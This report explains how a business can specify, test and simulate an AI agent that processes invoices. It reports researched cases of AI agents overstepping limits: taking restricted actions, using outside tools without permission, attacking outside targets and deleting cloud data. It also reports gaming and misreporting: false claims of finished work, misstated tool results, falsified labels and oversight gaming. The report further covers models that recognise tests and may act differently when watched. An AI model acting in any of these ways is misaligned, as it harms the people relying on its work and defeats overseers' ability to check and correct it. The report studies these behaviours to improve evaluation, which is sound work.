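"Ask if you are unsure" is a poor instruction because agents are bad at noticing when they should be unsure. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured several necessary facts in each task and gave agents a tool for asking a person about them. The best model solved about 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had full information, but under 40% when it had to work out what to ask.

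Those models date from early 2026, but more recent ones still rarely ask clarifying questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users. On information-finding tasks where the user had left a requirement unstated, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23.0% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. The models asked 609 questions in total, and 53% of these were about something the user had already stated.

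Missing records may also lead agents to do things they shouldn't. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested whether agents in simulated companies respect permissions they have to look up. In one task, an accounts supervisor asks for approval of a payment of 86,400. The supervisor's usual limit is 100,000, but a notice lowers it to 50,000, and the lower limit either already applies or takes effect later. In a follow-up with six models, agents took a restricted action in 3.5% of runs when the records showed it was not permitted, and in 10.3% when the records needed to decide were missing.

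That difference is less relevant to invoices than it looks. Four privacy tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 restricted actions with records missing. Without those tasks, the difference shrinks to 1.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The original difference is still a good reason for the wholesaler to include invoices with missing records in its test.

The specification should therefore name the gaps that require a question, such as a missing order number or delivery record, and say what happens until someone answers. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), clarifying the goal of a long task loses nearly all its value once the agent has done 10% of the work, while clarifying an input stays useful until about halfway. This suggests that the specification should settle questions about goals, such as whether to pay part of a disputed invoice, and leave the agent to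 ask about individual facts.

Too many questions are also a problem. Trinh and colleagues score this with precision p, the share of questions that address a real gap, and recall r, the share of gaps that the agent asks about. They combine the two as

F = 2pr / (p + r)

Suppose 100 of the month's invoices conflict with their orders, and the agent asks 300 questions, of which 90 are about those conflicts and 210 are needless. Then p is 0.3, r is 0.9 and F is 0.45. An agent with a p of 0.9 and an r of 0.3 would get the same F but miss 70 conflicts, which is far worse for the wholesaler than 210 needless questions. It is better to set separate limits for p and r. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which includes an invoice-checking task, likewise scores the share of faulty invoices caught separately, because missing one is the costly error.

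### What to test and what to enforce

Some acceptance criteria describe how well the agent should do its job, and testing can show whether it meets them. Others are limits that must hold even when the agent makes a mistake, so the systems around it must enforce them. Those systems must check every action automatically, because an agent may skip a check it is supposed to call itself, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out.

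DeputyBench gives an idea of how well judgement alone prevents prohibited actions, because Zhao and Lin removed a check in each task so that such actions could succeed. The two safest of their 12 models took prohibited actions in 0.9% of the runs designed to tempt them. This is impressive judgement, but not good enough to enforce a payment limit. The same two models left 11.6% and 15.8% of the legitimate tasks unfinished.

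The invoice agent has four main criteria. The first is that at most 2% of invoices may have a wrong outcome, or up to 80 a month if the agent handles all 4,000. A wrong outcome is a payment that fails the definition of a successful case, or a valid invoice left unpaid without a question. Needless questions have a separate limit, because otherwise the agent could meet the 2% by asking about everything. Testing can show whether the agent meets this criterion if clerks check the outcomes on a large enough sample. The wholesaler should also measure the clerks' own error rate, since 2% would be better than 3% but clearly worse than 0.5%.

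The second criterion allows a payment to an unverified bank account at most once in 10,000 invoices. At 4,000 invoices a month, that is one every two and a half months, far too rare for an ordinary test to detect. The payment system should therefore accept only accounts marked as verified, and only a clerk who has phoned the supplier on a known number should be able to mark them. Suppose the agent tries to pay an unverified account on one invoice in 200, and one in 50 of those accounts has been marked as verified by mistake. The combined rate is

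1/200 × 1/50 = 1/10,000

which just meets the criterion. But a convincing fraudster may fool both the agent and the clerk, and in that case the 1 in 50 is too optimistic. The wholesaler has to test the clerks' procedure as well as the agent.

No payment above $5,000 may go out without approval. Only the payment system has to enforce this rule, so the owner tests that system by trying to get around the limit. The tests should include a single unapproved payment just over the limit, two payments of $4,500 on one $9,000 invoice, and an approval given with the agent's own credentials, and all of these attempts should fail.

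The last criterion, that the agent must ask a person whenever order and invoice conflict, needs both approaches. Software can compare totals and quantities and block a payment if they differ, but it will not detect a line in the supplier's email explaining that two of the boxes are free replacements. For conflicts like that, the wholesaler has to plant examples in the test and set a minimum share that the agent must catch, such as 98%.

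### Fixed limits and free methods

One objection to writing all this down is that it defeats the purpose of buying a flexible agent. A developer interviewed by Cannavale and colleagues said that people choose agents because they work in a way "closer to human reasoning" than to a fixed series of steps. Experiments by Yang and colleagues also give the objection some support. They found that as prompts included more requirements, models' accuracy in following them fell by as much as 19%.

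The usual reply is that an owner can set the boundaries and forbid certain acts but leave the method to the agent. The invoice agent may search by order number or supplier name, read the delivery note first or last, and choose the wording of its emails. Most of the specification doesn't need to be in the prompt, because the payment system enforces part of it and the testers use the rest. If the wholesaler could write out every step in advance, it would be better off with ordinary software, as Arora and colleagues also argue.

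Limits make an agent somewhat less general. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges this but considers a narrow scope well suited to processing documents and claims. Limits can also help the agent do its job. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case where fixed checks on an agent's actions improved both safety and task success, because they blocked changes that would have made the task impossible to complete.

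The objection is strongest against the rules for handing cases to a person. If 30% of invoices differ from their orders by a few cents of rounding, an agent following a strict rule on conflicts would send the clerks 1,200 questions a month and save them little work. Allowing a difference of up to $1 would remove those questions and cost at most $1,200 a month, probably much less.

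## What laboratory evaluations show, and how far it carries

Once the wholesaler has written down its criteria, it can compare them with existing evidence. The supplier will probably provide a laboratory report, perhaps with a headline result that the agent handled 96% of test invoices correctly. The usefulness of that figure depends on how the supplier built the test and how much the accounts office differs from the laboratory.

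### How an evaluation is built

An agent evaluation needs tasks, an environment to do them in, tools, a grader that decides whether each attempt succeeded, and usually several runs of every task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how this works in the best-known set of coding tasks. Each task comes from a fault that programmers had already reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The agent receives the report and a copy of the project's code from just before the fix, and has to fix the fault itself. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen, and the agent succeeds only if every test passes. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass, which suggests that the agent has broken nothing else.

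An invoice evaluation could work in much the same way. A task might be to handle an emailed invoice for ten boxes when the warehouse received eight. The environment would be an invented mailbox, order database and payment ledger, which the tester resets before each run so that one run's payments don't affect the next. The agent would have its normal tools, connected to these test systems. Afterwards the grader would check that the ledger shows the right amount and account, and that nothing else has changed.

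To grade the agent's emails, testers use people or another language model with a rubric, a list of points to score. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked at more than 90 benchmarks and found that most use only one type of grading per task, although real work usually needs several. A grading model also needs checking. In *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026), experts rechecked 240 of the grading model's decisions and agreed with 93.8% of them. That is good, but if all the disagreements went the same way, they would move a score by about six points, which is as large as many of the differences between agents.

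Testers repeat each task because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time. If it succeeds with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, then over three runs

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)³

P(three successes) = p³

With p = 0.9, these come to 99.9% and 72.9%. A supplier could truthfully report either number, or the 90%. The invoice agent gets only one attempt at each payment, so the wholesaler should ask for p.

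### What a laboratory does well

A laboratory can give two agents the same invoices and records, which an office can't do with live work because it pays each invoice only once. The laboratory can also repeat the test months later. Hua and Lian rebuilt their test company three times and confirmed that every file was identical in all three copies. If an agent's score changes in such an environment, the cause is the agent or chance, not a change in the files. When the supplier offers a new model version, the laboratory can therefore run the same 500 invoices again and see what has changed.

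Laboratories are also the best place to test rare and dangerous situations. The wholesaler might receive three fraudulent requests to change bank details a year, so collecting 300 real ones would take a century. A tester can write 300 variations and run them in an afternoon with no money at risk.

Finally, laboratory testing can stop a bad release before it reaches customers. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. She said it was also more likely to push ahead without asking for permission, at times using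 outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

Both faults would matter in an accounts office. If an agent reports that it queried an invoice when it didn't, the supplier goes unpaid while the clerk believes the query was sent. The wholesaler would find this hard to discover on its own, because someone would have to compare the agent's reports with its logs in many cases.

A failed laboratory test is generally stronger evidence of how an agent will behave at work than a passed one. If a model deceives its users in a test, it does so in at least one kind of situation, and a similar one may come up at work. A pass covers only the situations that the testers thought of. But a faulty test can also produce a failure, so it is worth reading some of the failed cases before rejecting an agent.

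### Agents that pass and then fail

Many companies report that an agent passed their own tests and then failed in use. The technology news site VentureBeat asked about this several times in 2026. *The agent evaluation gap* (VentureBeat, 2026) reports that half of 157 enterprises had released an agent that passed internal evaluations and then failed a customer. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) covers the August survey of 140 people. Among those whose organisations test before release, 61% knew of at least one such failure in the previous 12 months, either of an agent or of a simpler feature built on a language model. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) gives a figure of 42% for October, but only about half of those failures reached customers. This suggests that the October figure comparable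 with August's 61% is roughly 21%.

The drop from 61% to 21% probably comes from who answered, or from how VentureBeat worded the question. Plumb acknowledges that the surveys had separate groups of respondents, made up of readers and panel members who chose to take part. A real fall of that size is hardly possible. If both surveys asked about the past 12 months, the periods overlap by ten months, so most companies with a failure in the first period should also have had one in the second.

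In surveys that rely on self-reports, a company that watches its agents closely will report more failures than a careless one. The surveys also count a company with one failure in 100 releases the same as a company whose only release failed. They are decent evidence that agents often fail after passing their tests, but the wholesaler can't use them to estimate how likely such a failure is.

Some of the tests were probably not very good either. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies with AI products. Nineteen relied on developers to test as a side task, seven had no explicit criteria, and 17 had little confidence that a model update would improve their product. At a company like that, "passed internal testing" may mean only that a developer tried the agent briefly and noticed no problems.

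### When the people who do the work grade it

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a more careful measurement in March 2026. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which code changes go into a project, from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests, and decided whether they would accept each one. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

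The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years before, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the best score anyone could expect and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it, so an agent whose changes were accepted 34% of the time scored 50%. Even after this correction, acceptance was on average about 24 percentage points below the automatic grade, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and others broke something else or failed to fix the fault.

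METR does not conclude that the agents lacked the ability. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may well do better. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook the lack of new tests in the agents' changes, which made acceptance easier.

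The study's method would suit the wholesaler well. If clerks are going to grade the agent's invoices, somebody should mix in some that other clerks have handled, without marking which are which. A 10% rejection rate for the agent looks less bad if the graders also reject 8% of their colleagues' invoices.

### Who chose the files

In most evaluations, somebody picks the documents the agent will need, whereas an employee has to find them. Hua and Lian measured how much difference this makes. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from the records of a real one, and two experts turned real events there into eight tasks, such as assessing a product's shelf life, with 72 scoring criteria. In one condition, the agent received everything an employee in the relevant job could see, which for some jobs was 775 files. In the other, it received only the files one of the experts had chosen for the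 task, typically nine. Three agents made 192 runs in total.

The agents met 76.7% of the criteria when given the files the experts chose, and 68.0% when given everything the employee could see. The 95% interval for the difference is wide, from 1.0 to 15.6 points, because there were only eight tasks. The difference seems to arise because the agents found the evidence they needed less often in the full set of files (72.8% of the time) than in the chosen files (90.4%). When they found it, they did about equally well in both conditions (82.7% and 84.2%).

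A demonstration could easily miss the difficulty of finding the right purchase order. The supplier attaches the correct order to each test invoice, and the agent matches them perfectly. At the wholesaler, the order may exist in three versions, one of them in an email thread about something else.

Switching from one expert's files to the other's also changed the score on the same task, by 6.6 points on average. That would make the choice of expert about a third as important as the choice between the strongest and the weakest agent. The real effect is probably smaller. The two experts chose the same files for three of the eight tasks, yet the score shifted by at least 1.2 points on every task, so some of the shift must be ordinary variation between runs. Each agent ran only twice with each expert's files. Overall, the two experts' choices raised scores by nearly the same amount, 9.1 and 8.2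 points.

### From one kind of work to another

Even a realistic test covers only some kinds of work. Lu and colleagues collected 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their main business, and tested complete commercial products on them. The best combination, the model Claude Opus 4.6 in the scaffold Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in another scaffold, Codex. Changing the scaffold had already made a difference of this size on benchmarks, and here it did so on companies' own tasks.

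The differences between fields were larger still. Scores ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. Part of that range may come from the grading, since each field had its own tasks and criteria, and some criteria may have been stricter. These models are from early 2026, and newer ones would no doubt score higher. But a supplier's product could still be good at five of the six fields in its average and poor at accounts.

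Even within accounts work, a good score on one duty may not predict performance on another. The wholesaler's agent will also write to suppliers who are desperate to be paid, and its score on routine matching is weak evidence of how well it will do that.

### A field test with imagined tasks

Evaluators can get closer to real use by bringing in ordinary users, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did in the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. NIST (2025) describes three levels of testing. In model testing, the application receives a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it in what NIST calls realistic settings. The applications were chatbots rather than agents, and their tasks were discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips.

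The field level was not very realistic. In plant terms, it was still a test at the supplier's works, with better simulated signals. Its instructions began with phrases such as "Suppose you want to plan some upcoming travel", and testers chatted until they felt they had the information they needed. They could bring in their own diets and favourite programmes, which fixed prompts don't allow. The questionnaire asked how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, but nobody checked whether they did, or whether the trains in the plan existed.

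Even so, the users changed the results. NIST published example risk scores from 0 to 10 for three applications, based partly on experts' labels of the conversations. The label-based risk was higher with field testers than with fixed prompts for the trip planner (3.06 against 0.72) and the television chatbot (3.58 against 2.29), but lower for the meal planner (3.56 against 6.30). One possible explanation is that the meal planner's eight fixed prompts contained many traps, including a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", while most people ask for ordinary meals. With only one application for each job, these scores can't establish a general pattern, but the meal planner's result is a good reason not to assume that real users always expose more risk than laboratory tests do.

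### When the laboratory underrates an agent

Like the meal planner, coding agents may have looked worse in a laboratory than they would in use. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its older model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. In 59.4% of the 138, the tests or the description had serious flaws. Some tests required a detail that the description never mentioned. For example, one problem's tests required a function called get_annotation, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for repairs to faults that the agent had not been asked to fix.

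OpenAI picked problems that models found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 if all the others were sound. METR's maintainers looked at 31 changes that the automatic tests had rejected, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one of the problems. The two results are compatible, because a flawed test lowers an agent's score only when it rejects correct work. The benchmark probably underrated agents by less than OpenAI's audit first suggests.

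The score also overstated the models' ability. The problems and their solutions are public, and every model that OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some of them from its training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Because of the errors in both directions, the score no longer measured ability well, and OpenAI stopped reporting it.

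If the supplier writes its own test invoices and never publishes them, the agent can't have memorized them, but the test can still be unfair. A grader might fail a correct payment because the agent wrote "2041" as the reference instead of "INV-2041". Hua and Lian's validation defense task went wrong in a less obvious way. Agents scored 13 points lower with the files the experts had chosen than with all the files, although they found the listed evidence equally often. The experts may have left out background material that they no longer needed themselves.

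Laboratory tests can also leave out help that an agent could get at the place of use. An agent that fails a confusing test invoice might have got it right at the wholesaler by asking a clerk. But agents seldom ask, so having a clerk available will prevent fewer failures than one might hope.

### Where the gap comes from

The evidence points to five differences between a laboratory and a workplace. Separating them is useful because a better test can almost eliminate some of them.

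| What differs | Evidence | What a better laboratory test can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | The same model scored 64.41 and 53.45 in Lu and colleagues' tests | Remove the difference by testing the exact product |
| Tasks | Scores from 30.0 to 62.0 across fields in the same tests | Remove most of it by using the owner's past cases |
| Grader | Maintainers' acceptance 24 points below the automatic grade | Remove much of it by having people who do the job grade a sample |
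| Data | 8.7 points between chosen files and everything an employee sees | Reduce it by supplying full records, but only past ones |
| Users | Risk scores rose for two of NIST's applications and fell for one | Reduce it slightly with recruited users |

The scaffold is the easiest to deal with. If the supplier's 96% comes from the same model in a different product, the wholesaler should ask for the test to be repeated on the product it is buying, with that product's instructions and settings. For the tasks, it can give the supplier a few hundred old invoices with the names and account numbers changed. The set should include the awkward invoices that the clerks remember and a record of how each case ended.

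Faults in the grader and the data can hide each other. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells an example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster by no longer storing any data, and it still passed the tests. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program could calculate each answer when needed. The requirements had never stated that a database must keep what people put into it, and the test data did not resemble what real users store. Correcting one of these faults would not necessarily have fixed the other. Likewise, an invoice agent that never opens the orders would score 100% if every test invoice were correct.

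Using an office's full records makes the test data more realistic, and replaying its recorded work, known as deployment simulation, makes the test more realistic still. But old records can't include next month's new suppliers or a future error in the price list, and they can't show whether the agent's connection to the live order database works. Some models can also recognise a test, which limits how much even a perfect copy of the office can show about their behaviour in the real one.

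Users are the hardest part of the workplace to reproduce in a laboratory. A supplier can pay people to play the wholesaler's clerks, but they will probably read each approval request more carefully than the real clerks would, because they know somebody is studying them and they have no other work to do. The real clerks will also have to answer the phone and finish 200 other invoices.

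## Simulating the site, and whether the agent can tell

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test, or its reasoning that it is in one. It matters because the owner wants to know how the agent behaves at work. If the invoice agent checks bank details thoroughly only when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how safe the wholesaler's money is. The score can also be too low. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. A simulation of the site can reduce both errors if it is realistic enough that the agent doesn't notice it is simulated.

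### How researchers measure awareness

The simplest method is to ask the model whether it is looking at a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They either showed a model two transcripts and asked which came from a test, or gave it one finished transcript and asked whether it was a test. This probably overestimates awareness during normal work, because the question prompts the model to look for signs of a test.

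Researchers can also search the model's reasoning, the text it writes before acting, for remarks that it may be in a test. This gives a lower limit on how often the model suspects a test, since it may not write its suspicion down. Such remarks can become less common even as the model recognises more tests when asked afterwards. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's results for two versions of Claude Opus. When AISI asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility unprompted in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. A supplier could publish only the second comparison and present it as progress.

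A broader measure counts metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" when the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. For example, the invoice agent is metagaming if it reasons that a reviewer will probably check the amount, and oversight gaming if it then skips the bank account because it expects nobody to check that.

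So far, reading a model's internal activity has not proved more reliable than reading its text for telling whether it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that all six models studied had internal activity that distinguished test prompts from real ones to some extent. Every model scored above 0.7 at its best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But this internal signal was almost unrelated to what the models wrote about being in a test, with correlations below 0.19. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. None of the methods they tried for reading internal activity could reliably predict the sign. Owners rarely have access to a model's internals, but for now that access would add little.

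### Cues from the task and from the surroundings

Souly and colleagues distinguish between an agent's awareness of being tested that comes from the task and awareness that comes from the environment. An email that changes a supplier's bank details an hour before a large payment makes the task suspicious in any mailbox, and the environment is suspicious too if the mailbox contains nothing else.

A real fraud attempt would contain the same task cues as a good imitation. If those cues make the agent suspicious in the test, they will probably do so at work too, so the result is still informative. Testers should concentrate on removing environment cues, which are more harmful because they disappear once the agent is in use.

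To separate the two, Souly and colleagues took records of their own institute's work with the coding agent Claude Code. They had a model summarise the tasks, then re-ran them in a simulation where another model played the user and invented the tools' responses. The tested models could hardly distinguish these re-runs from the originals. The best one, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. When the simulation instead offered opportunities to sabotage AI safety research, the models recognised it as a simulation much more easily, and their explanations often mentioned the high stakes.

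The order of the tasks also matters. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested whether models would carry out harmless-sounding instructions for a robot in scenes with a hidden hazard. In early versions, models that met the hazard immediately often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two ordinary tasks from the same shift first. The wholesaler should likewise scatter its planted fraud attempts among ordinary invoices. The agent may also be less alert after processing 200 routine invoices, and the wholesaler needs to know that.

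### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Some experiments have found large effects. *Value Leakage* (2026) told models at the start of a prompt that the prompt was part of a test of their behaviour. The models mentioned the test more often, and the measured bias fell greatly. Donnelly and colleagues also cite an experiment in which inserting or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions.

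Donnelly and colleagues, however, also cite a study of open-weight models, which anyone can download, in which inserting or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model that spots every test may still behave as it would at work.

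None of these experiments fully settles the question. Telling a model that it is being tested is close to telling it to be careful, so the result may not apply to a model that only suspects it. Some researchers instead adjust a model's internal activity to make it more or less aware of being tested. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns that this may directly affect the model's tendency to refuse requests. A change in behaviour may therefore not be due to awareness. Experiments that edit the written reasoning can't rule out that suspicions the model never writes down affect its behaviour.

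Evaluators have become cautious as a result. Heidari and colleagues mention one that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested. The safety lab Apollo Research did assess OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the results appear in the model's system card. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), against 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra stated that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, does not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

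AISI had the opposite problem when it gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and was sometimes right. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the targets weren't real, the test overstates the danger. AISI doesn't yet know whether it does. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models exceeded their instructions after wrongly stating that parts of a real environment were simulated. An invoice agent that mistakes a real bank for a simulated one would be worse than an agent that never considers whether it is being tested.

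A sensible response is to give the model as few clues as possible that it is being tested. Discarding every test it might have recognised would be excessive when the evidence is this mixed.

### Replaying real conversations

Real conversations contain few signs of a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI developed to take advantage of this. It has five steps:

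1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the list of categories and the grading instructions, then measure how often each category occurs. These rates are the predictions.
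5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

If X is the new model and Y the current one, the predicted rate for category c is r_c(X→Y), the rate at which X misbehaves in conversations that began with Y. The true rate, after release, is r_c(X). The two can differ because people use X differently from Y, or because the simulation doesn't run X exactly as the real product does. They can also differ by chance when the misbehaviour is rare.

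The last step is the most unusual. Laboratory tests rarely produce a number that anyone can later check against real use.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, including hateful content and false claims to have finished a task. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the predictions before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release. They analysed the earlier releases in retrospect.

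### How good the predictions were

The researchers checked whether simulation could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with a set of OpenAI's usual tests, made up of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, while the usual tests did so 54% of the time. With categories that the usual tests don't cover included, simulation was right 84% of the time.

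The 92% and 54% come from just 13 cases, of which simulation got 12 right and the usual tests 7. Three of the five cases that only simulation got right concern extremism. The usual tests had found no extremist replies before or after each release, so they predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Across all 27 comparable cases, including small changes, simulation got 20 right and the usual tests 16. Simulation is probably better, but by a smaller margin than 92% to 54%.

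Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Simulation was closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in 8. But counting only rates that changed favors simulation over a method that assumes no change, and nobody knows in advance which rates will change.

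Four of the categories are especially relevant to an agent. The table shows how many of every 100,000 replies fell into each.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
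| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The prediction in the first row is impressive because it correctly showed that misstatements about tools would triple. The researchers finalized it after GPT-5.4's release, but before they had seen the outcomes. An accounts office would want to know about such an increase before accepting a new version. In the other three rows, assuming no change would have been more accurate than the prediction.

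The least accurate prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the prediction. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the separate software they used to generate replies, and say they have since fixed this. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5 times. This is a reason for the wholesaler to put more effort into copying its systems accurately than into choosing exactly the right months of invoices.

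The method did much better at hiding the test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it identified 98.9 to 100% of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. For simulated conversations, this rate and the rates of stated suspicion and metagaming were all within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real conversations. The traditional tests were easy to identify, though, because many contained obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Souly and colleagues' re-runs suggest that a carefully built test can be much harder to spot.

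### Simulating the tools

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, whereas a chatbot's next reply often depends only on the conversation. Describing a situation to a model and asking what it would do may therefore mislead a tester. In Alt's robot experiments, six models acted unsafely in 14% of cases when they answered a question in chat, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. The three open-weight models accounted for the whole increase.

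Connecting an unproven agent to live systems could cause the damage that the test should prevent, and rebuilding every system exactly is often impractical. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 recorded tasks from OpenAI employees' work with the coding agent Codex, and gave the simulator four kinds of help, all of which have an equivalent in accounts.

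| Help for the simulator | How it helps with coding | Equivalent for invoices |
|---|---|---|
| The original record | The same request gets the same response, including any failure | Logs of the clerks' searches, including the morning the order database was down |
| Files from the time of the task | The simulator runs a command on them and returns the real output | Orders and delivery records as they stood when the invoice arrived |
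| Past tool requests and responses | The simulator sees what a typical response looks like | Confirmations and error messages from the payment system |
| Read-only access to network services | The simulator can look things up but not change them | Searches of the live supplier file |

To measure realism, they showed a model two endings of the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulation had no extra help, the model mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. Each kind of help appeared to make the simulation more convincing on its own, and the gains added up. With all four, the model was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

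In this test, the same model, GPT-5.4, was both the simulator and the judge, and a stronger judge might detect more. The original record is also less useful if the new model approaches the task very differently. For the invoice agent, the original record would come from a clerk, who may have remembered an order that the agent has to search for.

OpenAI later used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval. In this comparison, the judge picked the simulated ending 42.6% of the time. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records.

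The 42.6% measures how well a judge can spot the simulation when it sees both versions. OpenAI considers this figure more informative, because the original records come from several models and are hard to compare with Astra's. But the 9.6% is closer to what an owner needs to know, because it measures how often Astra became suspicious while doing the work. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Stated suspicion therefore probably doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated suspicion still could.

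### Running the agent in its real scaffold

The scaffold may also reveal to the agent that it is being tested. In many simulated tests, the model playing the environment also makes up the standing instructions and the list of tools, often unconvincingly. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, instead ran the tested model inside a real coding scaffold, such as Claude Code or Codex. Their software intercepts the messages between the scaffold and the model. The tested model receives the scaffold's real instructions, tool descriptions and reminders, while another model plays the user and the tools.

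They then asked a copy of the tested model to compare each test with a real transcript. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of comparisons in which the test seemed more realistic rose from 9% to 21%. For four other models, the share started between 0.1% and 2% and rose to only 2% or 3%. Only the improvements for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. The models mentioned the test about as often as before.

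A second technique brought further gains. The simulating model drafts each message or tool response, a copy of the tested model criticises the draft, and the more realistic version goes into the test. The two techniques together brought GPT-5.5 to 9%, but the second also made the tests drift from their original purpose, especially with GPT-5.5.

These figures are far below OpenAI's 49.5%, probably because Ahlqvist and colleagues had to simulate much more. Their simulator generated whole sessions, mostly in high-stakes situations, whereas Williams and colleagues kept the real conversation and simulated only the ending. Even when Ahlqvist and colleagues started with the first message from each of 50 real coding tasks, neither technique reached 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Testers with real records should therefore use as much of them as possible.

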